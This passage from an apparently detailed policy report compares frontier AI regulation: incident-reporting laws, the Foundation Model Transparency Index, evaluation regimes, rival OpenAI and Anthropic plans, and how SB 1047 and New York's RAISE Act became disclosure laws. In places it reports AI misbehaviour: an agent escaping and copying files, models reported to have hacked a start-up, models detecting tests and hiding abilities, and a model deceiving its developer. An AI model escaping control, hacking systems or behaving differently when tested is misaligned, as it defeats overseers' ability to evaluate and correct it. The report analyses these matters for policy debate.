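| EU | AI Office and perhaps a national authority | 6 March, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code | Nothing on a fixed date |

The 72 hours in New York and Illinois start on Monday morning if the company then knew enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident had occurred. Its lawyers can't delay that start just by putting off a formal decision. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, and that date is easier to dispute.

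None of the state laws requires the company to tell the public, or even the firm whose files the agent copied, although data breach laws might. All three exempt incident reports from public records requests. The agencies may pass a report to other parts of government, but their yearly public summaries must be anonymous and combine information from different incidents. If only one incident occurred that year, readers might guess which company was involved, though the agency could leave out details for security reasons.

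If the company decides that the escape doesn't count, the states may learn of it only from an employee. In California and Illinois, a safety team member who reasonably believed the company had broken the law could report it to the Attorney General, and the company couldn't lawfully retaliate. New York's final act has no such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

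The public can find out about an incident if the company chooses to disclose it. In July 2026 the Guardian reported OpenAI's statement that its models had gone rogue and hacked a start-up. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* identifies this as a controversy involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A duty to file a confidential report would not have required OpenAI to make a public statement. All four regimes would disappoint someone who supports "incident reporting" so that the public hears about such cases.

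### What companies disclose in practice

The most thorough measure of company disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. The third edition came out in December 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described it as current in October 2026.

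*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into a model, such as its training data, computing power and energy use, 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and what happens as a result. The researchers invited companies to submit reports, gathered the information themselves for six that didn't, and let companies respond before finalizing the scores.

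The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and what effects the models have. Most reported tests of abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests, so readers can't easily tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorization.

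The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the apparent collapse in 2025 may partly reflect changes to the index. The 2025 edition revised the indicators, making several harder to satisfy, and added companies that scored badly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that scores fell for seven of the nine companies assessed in both 2024 and 2025, so the new companies can't be the whole explanation, though the harder indicators could be. There is also some direct evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

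The Index was compiled before the state laws took effect, so it can't show whether they work. Even a later edition might show little effect, because the laws require different information from what the Index measures. SB 53 requires essentially none of the information covered by the 34 indicators on what went into a model, so a company could comply fully and score zero on all of them. The EU comes closer by requiring a summary of training data.

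The reverse also happens. METR's comparison of twelve companies' safety frameworks, from the same month, included xAI, which scored 14 points, but not IBM, which scored 95. An artist who wants to know whether a company trained on her paintings would find IBM far more transparent. Someone worried about a model escaping might care more that xAI had published a plan for loss of control. Both can say they want transparency, but neither one's proposal includes the other's, so a law that satisfied one could give the other none of what they wanted.

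### Disclosure as a first step and as the end point

Some supporters see disclosure as a step toward stronger rules. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) argued that disclosure had been the right approach earlier but was no longer enough. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or behave dangerously on its own, but didn't know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. If companies disclosed their tests and incidents, legislators could use the evidence to write narrower rules later. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

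Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding regulation, including government power to block the release of models that fail external tests. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says showed serious risks to cybersecurity. This may be a good reason for stronger rules, but it is weak evidence that disclosure laws lead to them. Anthropic built the model and would have known its capabilities even without a disclosure law, and SB 53 had been in force for less than six months. Better evidence would be a case in which legislators learned something new from a required report and acted on it. California's first public summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027, so it is too early to expect many such cases.

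The state laws partly support Amodei's view. New York cut the deadline from California's 15 days to 72 hours and raised the penalty for repeat violations, and Illinois then added yearly outside audits. But the laws haven't grown steadily stricter, since New York also dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protection in its earlier drafts, as MultiState notes. The additions are also all forms of disclosure. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

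Disclosure laws could also make stronger rules less likely. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since frontier developers will operate in all of them. Companies that have built their compliance programs around that standard will have some reason to oppose anything stricter, and legislators may feel they have already dealt with the problem.

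The opposing view is that disclosure should be the end point. Someone who holds it can accept everything Amodei wrote about 2024 and think it still applies. Regulators often know less than the companies they regulate, and an agency that can block a release may be slow or may favour its political friends. Amodei himself wants safeguards against such favouritism. If companies have to publish what they know, customers, insurers, journalists and courts can respond without anyone needing a licence.

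The Index offers modest support for this. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed far more than the rest, perhaps because business customers can insist on answers before signing a contract. But there were only four such companies, and ordinary users have much less bargaining power. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where companies are most secretive.

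A bigger problem is that the laws keep some of the most important information from the people who are supposed to respond to it. Customers and insurers can't react to a confidential report of an escaped agent. California's Office of Emergency Services can read the report and pass it on, but under SB 53 it can't stop the company from using the model. If disclosure is meant to be enough on its own, either more of these reports have to become public, despite the security risks, or someone who receives them needs the power to act. Confidentiality matters less if disclosure is a first step, as long as legislators learn enough to write the next law.

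Published tests may also stop being informative. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares frontier models with COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is hard to check mainly because its owner keeps the method secret, so forced disclosure would largely solve the problem. Some recent AI models, however, can detect that they are in a test and change their behaviour, so a company could publish the results honestly and still mislead readers. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, based on six cases that he rated alone. The hypothesis seems right about test results but weaker for other kinds of disclosure. Reports of incidents outside tests, for example, would still be useful, and might become more so as tests become less reliable.

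Some in the industry object even to the disclosure requirements that states have chosen. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued against SB 53, complaining that it was "untethered to measurable standards" and that its vague reporting duties would burden companies, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). Someone who wants much stricter regulation could make the same complaint about standards, but would want them added to the bill.

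For now, people who see disclosure as a first step and people who see it as the end point can both support SB 53 and have the same actions in mind. They would disagree about what should happen if a company reported that its model had become dangerous but kept selling it. Amodei would want the government to be able to stop the sales, while someone who thinks disclosure is enough would want to make sure customers had read the report.

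## Evaluations, from voluntary tests to power to block a release

A company that publishes a bad test result can usually release the model anyway. People who support "evaluations" disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop it. The word covers at least five arrangements, which form a rough ladder:

1. *Self-testing.* The company tests its own model and decides what to do about the results.
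2. *Publication.* The company also publishes the results.
3. *Testing by agreement.* A government institute tests the model because the company has agreed to let it.
4. *Compulsory outside testing.* The law requires a test by the government or by a qualified third party.
5. *Power to refuse.* A public body can stop a release because of the result.

Rivera wants evaluation results to be published, while Holt wants a power to block releases. Stronger oversight doesn't always give the public more information, since a government institute may keep its findings secret.

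Holt's licence is also a *release gate*, a rule that a company may not release a model until a named body accepts its test results or safeguards. A power to block a release can be weaker than a release gate if companies may release by default and the agency has to step in to stop them.

### Testing by agreement

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release and study them afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements. These five are all the major US frontier developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

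By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can test what the underlying model can do. This is probably a tougher test than many of those companies publish. But CAISI describes the benefits as shared information and voluntary product improvements, and a company that gets a bad report decides how to respond. The UK's AI Security Institute also works in partnership with developers, not as a licensing body.

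On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out any reading that would create a compulsory licence or permit.

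*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes this arrangement as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. That may be right, since companies that want the government's goodwill could find the offer hard to decline. The claim is difficult to check because officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

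Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that, according to its sources, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. If so, it may reach beyond cyberattacks. Officials from several agencies would share the review, so it is unclear who would make the decision. The framework also excludes *open models*, whose weights anyone can download, even though a company can't take these models back once it releases them.

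### Compulsory tests and powers to restrict

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to hand over any information the program needed, which could include the model's weights, code and training data. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. A year of violation would therefore cost a company at least $365 million, far more than the maximum fine for a violation of California's disclosure law.

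The bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release, although it looks like a release gate. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but a developer that had cooperated could release the model even if the report described it as dangerous. The bill also doesn't specify what taking part involves, so a developer that had enrolled and answered every request might be able to release its model before the department had finished the tests.

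Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025), a post on a specialist blog, notes that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, but calls it de facto regulation that would certainly grow into actual regulation. The bill lends this prediction some support because it would give the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements. But Congress would have to enact that system, and the testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

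*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Holt could agree with that argument and still find that their bill doesn't provide a licence.

Other proposals in Congress come closer to letting the government block a release. The Frontier Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create an official to license independent assessors. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would depend on the risk itself rather than on a failed test, though a failed test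 might be good evidence of the risk.

Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also discussing letting the government block unsafe models, a decision companies could challenge in federal court. Those talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Federal testing in the United States still depends on companies agreeing to it.

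The European Commission already has some power to restrict models. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. It can request access to the model and appoint outside experts to test it. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. But developers don't need the AI Office's approval before they release a model in Europe.

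### The two companies' plans

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal law, is dated the same day as Trump's order. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published a rival framework alongside Amodei's essay on policy.

The two companies' plans overlap substantially. Both would require developers to test for severe risks, publish a safety framework and a summary of the test results, report serious incidents, secure their unreleased weights and protect whistleblowers. Both companies also want regular checks by outsiders. The plans would impose much the same requirements on a harmless model, but they differ more on what happens when something goes wrong.

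| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Developers of "the most capable" models, with no figure for the threshold |
| Risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment, and AI that speeds up its own development |
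| Outside tester | An independent evaluator, perhaps with a licence; a government agency could later take over | CAISI, plus private assessors that it certifies |
| Timing | Within six months of the law, then regularly | Before public release, once CAISI has the capacity |
| Unfinished test | A violation that the agency could act on | Developer may release without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline |
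| Bad result | Possible fines, a ban on further releases, or limits on models already in use | CAISI recommends safeguards; developer decides and publishes its response |
| Fines | Increase with repeat violations and worldwide revenue | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts |
| State laws | Congress may override them only with a federal law at least as strong as this framework | Congress should override those on the same risks once a federal framework is in place |

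OpenAI would require a government test before release but wouldn't let the tester stop the release. Anthropic would let an agency act against dangerous models but doesn't clearly require the outside test to come before release. Its evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report, which might be six months old, so a new model could go on sale between reviews. The possible ban also applies to *further* models until the developer corrects the violation. Neither plan alone comes close to Holt's licence, but a law that combined OpenAI's timing with Anthropic's powers would.

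The plans also have nearly opposite defaults for an unfinished test. OpenAI's version would let developers release models that CAISI lacked the staff to test, so more untested models would be released as CAISI got busier. Under Anthropic's version, a developer without a completed evaluation would be in violation, as would one that gave its evaluator too little time or access.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that CAISI could shift the emphasis from accountability after harm occurs to prevention. But under this plan, CAISI can prevent harm only if the developer takes its advice. Some developers probably would, especially if they had to publish that advice along with their response. The plan is weakest against a developer that is racing a competitor or is confident that CAISI is wrong.

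Anthropic's proposal sounds stronger in some sources than in others. The simplest version is the Axios headline, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. In his essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted releases "blocked or reversed" if the models fell short of high safety standards. In the framework itself, Anthropic firmly states that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" dangerous models, but it offers the details as options for legislators to combine and suggests that they could begin with something lighter.

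Some of those options would severely restrict the agency. One would let it impose penalties only by going to court, and another would bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. If the developer and the evaluator had both done their work properly and judged a model safe, the agency couldn't stop it, even if its own scientists thought the model could help start a pandemic. The choice of evaluator would then be very important, and Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning them at random so that developers can't pick a lenient one.

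Anthropic has some reason to want limits on officials' discretion. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen restrictions on the use of its models in autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", Tom's Hardware reported. Officials would have much more leverage in such a dispute if an agency could block any release it disliked.

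### Whether OpenAI's plan could work as written

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a detailed criticism of OpenAI's plan under the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan argues that the plan lists obligations without stating the steps that have to come first. Before CAISI can run a compulsory test, someone has to develop the test, hire people who can run it and arrange for other agencies to share classified data. Before private assessors can examine a company, the assessors have to exist and CAISI has to certify them. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself. Khan expects this work to take years, although OpenAI gives much of it only a sentence or two.

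The order matters most for state laws, because Congress could override them as soon as it passed a bill. If it did so before the federal tests were working, developers would no longer have to meet California's requirements on these risks and would face little in their place.

"Unstated" is a little unfair to OpenAI, since its plan delays the compulsory test until CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, and recommends adding new responsibilities gradually. The criticism is stronger on state laws, which OpenAI would override when the federal framework is "in place". That could mean that Congress has passed the framework or that it works. Anthropic's plan has a milder version of the same problem, because it would allow an override once Congress "enacts" a strong enough law. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist, so even a strong law could take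 effect with too few people to carry it out.

Khan also questions why OpenAI wants a new industry of private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government might be able to assess them itself. That could be quicker to set up, and the companies wouldn't be paying their own examiners. The government would still need money and staff. An earlier draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan thinks the main difficulty would be competing with AI companies for scarce experts. For missed deadlines, Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the developer release automatically.

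### A model that fails a biological-weapons test

Suppose a large US developer has trained a closed model with more than 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it on Friday in the United States and Europe. On the Monday before, testers find that the model gives people with little training accurate help in making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards don't reliably prevent this. The developer wants to release it anyway. The table treats each proposal as if it were already law and working.

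| Arrangement | What happens next | Can the developer release on Friday? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-testing and publication under California's law | Developer must follow its own safety framework and summarize its risk assessment in the report on the new model | Yes, unless its framework forbids it |
| US and UK testing agreements | Institute can share its findings and suggest improvements | Yes |
| Executive order | Nothing under the cyber benchmark; the unpublished framework may cover more, but is voluntary | Yes |
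| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Energy Department reports the risk and recommends ways to contain it | Yes, if the developer has taken part and handed over what the department asked for |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI recommends safeguards; developer must publish the findings and its response | Yes, once CAISI has finished or missed its deadline |
| Frontier Act | Commerce secretary may suspend or restrict development | Yes, unless the secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
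| Anthropic's plan | Developer must publish a summary of the result; agency may seek fines, a ban or limits on use | Unclear; it depends on the options legislators choose and on when the evaluator reports |
| EU AI Act | Developer must reduce the risk; Commission may investigate and tell it to restrict or withdraw the model | It needs no approval, but the release would probably break the Act |

No outside body has a rule under which the failed test would automatically stop the release. The closest thing is the developer's own framework, which California's law makes binding but the developer can rewrite. In the other cases where anyone could stop the release, an official would have to decide to act, possibly by Friday.

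People who want a power to refuse a release would still be divided if the model gave dangerous help only when testers had switched its safeguards off, as testers at CAISI often do. Anthropic's list of violations covers models "as deployed", with active safeguards taken into account, so this model would probably pass. Someone who worries that thieves will steal the weights and remove the safeguards might want to hold it back. Both sides could say they want to block any model that fails a biological-weapons test, but disagree about whether this one had failed.

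### What a gate needs from a test

A report can present an uncertain result as uncertain, but a decision on whether to block a release has to be yes or no. Making that decision from a test result requires a pass mark, and any pass mark will produce mistakes. Suppose 4 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 3 of those 4 along with 12 of the 96 harmless ones. Readers of a report would learn that a flagged model has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous (3 out of 15), and experts could examine all 15 more closely. Using this test alone to decide releases would block 12 harmless models and let one dangerous model through.

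A stricter pass mark would catch more dangerous models but also hold back more harmless ones. Two people who accept these numbers may still want different pass marks if one expects a dangerous model to cause a few thefts and the other expects it to cause a pandemic. Neither company proposes a number. Anthropic's standard is a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and Reuters couldn't determine what would count as "reasonable" precautions in the Senate talks.

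The test also has to be *valid*, meaning it measures the danger it is supposed to measure. A model might do well on written questions about viruses and be of little use to someone in a laboratory. Khan notes that even biological and cyber abilities lack agreed methods of evaluation. A report can mention that limitation, but if an agency blocks a release, the company may sue, and the agency would then have to defend its test in court.

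Validity also depends on who designs the test. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would work with developers on methods for measuring self-improving AI, using measurements the developers supply. Khan argues that companies would then shape what counts as dangerous even if CAISI formally wrote the standard. The companies' help is hard to avoid because they employ so many of the experts, but Khan thinks published methods and independent checks would limit their influence.

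Evaluation is harder when models can recognize tests. Rost feared that such models would make honest reports misleading, and if releases need official approval, the same mistake could get a dangerous model approved. A model may be able to hide an ability it has but can hardly demonstrate one it lacks. Failing a well-designed biological test is therefore good evidence that a model is dangerous, while passing is weaker evidence that it is safe. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP in December 2026 that it was getting harder to understand why models do what they do. If so, testers will also find it harder to tell a safe model from one that is hiding a dangerous ability.

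Supporters of a power to block releases can reply that car regulators have faced the same problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and regulators now test cars on the road as well. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill similarly calls for "blind" evaluations and for attacks by testers as skilled as sophisticated criminals. Evaluators working inside a company might also notice behaviour that a short test would miss. These methods would probably help, but AI models, unlike car software, can get better at detecting tests with each new version.

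Another reply is that weak tests are a reason not to treat a pass as final. Europe's power to recall a model helps because the Commission can respond to what the model does after release, but a recall can't undo a pandemic. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's reliance on disclosure and legal liability, which might work well for most harms but would come too late for a catastrophe.

People who want evaluations to lead only to reports can answer that the power to block a release also does harm when slow or biased officials hold it. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from blocking a company's release is a legitimate aim, but sees giving up the power to block as a real loss for safety.

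The weakness of current tests seems to be a better argument against a fixed pass mark than against giving an agency any power to block a release. The agency could consider several tests, the safeguards and the developer's record, and a court could review its decision. But the agency would need to use its own judgment, which Anthropic's strictest option would not allow.

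## How two state bills on dangerous models became disclosure laws

California's legislature in 2024 and New York's in 2025 passed bills that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed the bill there, and New York's governor signed hers only after legislators agreed to remove the ban. Both states ended up with the disclosure laws described earlier. The bill texts show exactly what was removed, but the reasons are harder to establish.

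### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, plus some expensive modified versions. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety plan that included a testing procedure. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, not to weights other people had downloaded.

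Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm, the bill prohibited the developer from releasing the model, or from using it except for training, evaluation or complying with the law.

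Unlike under Holt's licence, no official had to approve a release. The developer judged the risk first, and the Attorney General could go to court if he disagreed. The court could compare the developer's safety plan with those of companies with similar models when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

The Attorney General could seek damages or a court order to stop a violation. If the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, he could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, those limits would be $20 million and $60 million. The developer in the previous section whose model failed a biological-weapons test would probably have broken this law by releasing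 it on the Friday, though the state would have had to act quickly to prevent the release.

### Supporters of testing who opposed the bill

Several companies that resisted SB 1047 had already promised to do some of what it required. Fortune (2024) noted that Google, Meta and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration to manage AI risks. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic pointed out that 16 companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for testing whether their models could cause catastrophic harm. Wiener said his bill merely codified commitments the large companies had made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

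Opponents mostly accepted the bill's aim in their letters. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called protecting Californians a laudable goal but argued that the bill wouldn't achieve it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepted an "important and appropriate role" for government but considered its requirements premature (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). OpenAI (2024) wanted federal regulation instead. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticized a single provision of his bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

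Opposition came from Wiener's own party as well as from industry. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed late amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Anthropic first offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it, and got many but not all of the changes it wanted. In August, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it wasn't certain.

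In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the bill's safeguards mostly required a company to have a policy, tell people what it was and follow it. If so, the bill mainly added two things to the companies' promises, a penalty for breaking them and a limit on risk that a company couldn't rewrite.

### The veto and the bill that replaced it

California's governor, Gavin Newsom (2024), vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public "a false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also disliked applying stringent standards to a large system's most basic functions. But he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. He didn't specifically object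 to the shutdown duty, the audits or the ban on releasing dangerous models.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Its June 2025 report endorsed no particular bill. According to supporters quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of Wiener's next bill, the group based its advice on "trust but verify". It called for more openness about companies' safety practices, a system for reporting incidents and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

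SB 53 followed that advice fairly closely. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), kept the published safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protection, though the whistleblower protection covers fewer people. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown duty, the damages, the audits, and a duty on data centres to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. But SB 53 went further than SB 1047 on publication. SB 1047 would have made companies keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, while SB 53 makes large companies publish a summary of the results with each new model.

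Amendments shortly before SB 53 passed removed outside audits from the bill, reduced the fines and relaxed the reporting rules, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Supporters had praised a provision that let the Attorney General update which companies the law covered, but in the final text a state department can only recommend changes.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 even though it uses the same compute threshold and applies most of its duties only to large companies, which was the problem he had complained about most. He could consistently reply that a badly placed threshold matters less when companies only have to publish documents, but that suggests he cared more about how strict the duties were than about which models they covered.

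### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act began with the same kinds of safeguards. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), introduced that March, included yearly outside audits and whistleblower protection. Legislators had removed both by the time they passed the bill in June, before the governor began rewriting it.

The June version, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), still prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from conduct by a model that would be a serious crime if a person did it. "Deploying" included some internal use as well as release. The bill also covered models made by *distillation* (training a smaller model on a larger one's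 outputs) if the computing power for the distillation cost over $5 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with California's text, almost word for word, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. New York governors can agree to sign a bill in return for a second bill that amends it. The sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, used this process to win some concessions. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a requirement to describe safety measures in detail, and a new office to oversee the law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which made the changes, also lets that office consider additional reporting requirements.

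The sponsors didn't win back the ban on deploying dangerous models, the coverage of distilled models or the duty to keep repeatable test records. They also lost the requirement to report some thefts of model weights before anyone is hurt. The June version required developers to tell the state within 72 hours if a theft was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law requires them to report a theft only if it results in death or injury. California's two bills differ in the same way. The San Francisco Public Press describes the result as reporting only after harm has occurred. That slightly overstates the change, because a model deceiving its developer can still count as a reportable incident before anyone is hurt.

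Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That explains the narrower definition of an incident better than it explains the removal of the ban on dangerous models, since she could have asked legislators to define "unreasonable risk" instead.

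### The provisions in both final laws

The table compares the two bills as their legislatures first passed them with the laws that followed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, amended | In both final laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger:** model | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Yes, with no cost test |
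| **Trigger:** company, for the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes |
| **Decider:** is the risk acceptable? | Developer, then a court | Developer | Developer, then a court | Developer | Developer only |
| **Obligation:** dangerous model | Don't release it or use it internally | Follow own safety plan | Don't release it or use it internally | Follow own safety plan | Ban removed |
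| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and implement | Publish and follow | Yes |
| Summary of test results with each model | Not published | Published | Not published | Published | Yes |
| Ability to shut down | Required | No | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | No | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, on evidence of greater risk | 15 days, mostly after harm | 72 hours, on evidence of greater risk | 72 hours, mostly after harm | Yes, but mostly after harm |
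| Whistleblower protection | Employees and safety contractors | Staff who manage serious risks | No | No | No |
| **Enforcement** | Up to 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost; damages; court orders | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million; court orders | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Smaller penalties only |

The biggest change is in who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under both original bills, a court could have ruled that a model was too dangerous even if the developer had followed its own plan. Under both final laws, a court can't penalize a company simply because its plan accepts too much risk.

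### Whether the surviving text is a real agreement

On one reading, bargaining removed the provisions people had only seemed to agree on and left the ones they accepted. California's Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, and Anthropic supported it. In New York, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) had lobbied against the RAISE Act but welcomed the final deal as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy", and the bill's sponsors called the deal a victory. All of them were responding to specific legal duties, so their support is better evidence of agreement than support for a label would be.

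But New York's law adds little evidence beyond California's, because Hochul started from a copy of SB 53 and the two states didn't arrive at the same text independently. The text also required little of the largest companies. SB 53's supporters argued its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

Some business groups didn't accept even that much. After the 2024 veto, the California Chamber of Commerce's president said in a chamber statement that efforts to promote AI safety through regulation were "critical". But the chamber was still on the official list of SB 53's opponents in September 2025. That list may be slightly out of date, since one objection printed with it is to a $100 million cost threshold that was no longer in the final bill.

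On the other reading, the text mainly reflects who had power. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had more than $100 million and attacked Bores, who was running for Congress. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had spent over $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York during 2025. Meta put $65 million into two funds focused mostly on California candidates, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53, the bill it endorsed.

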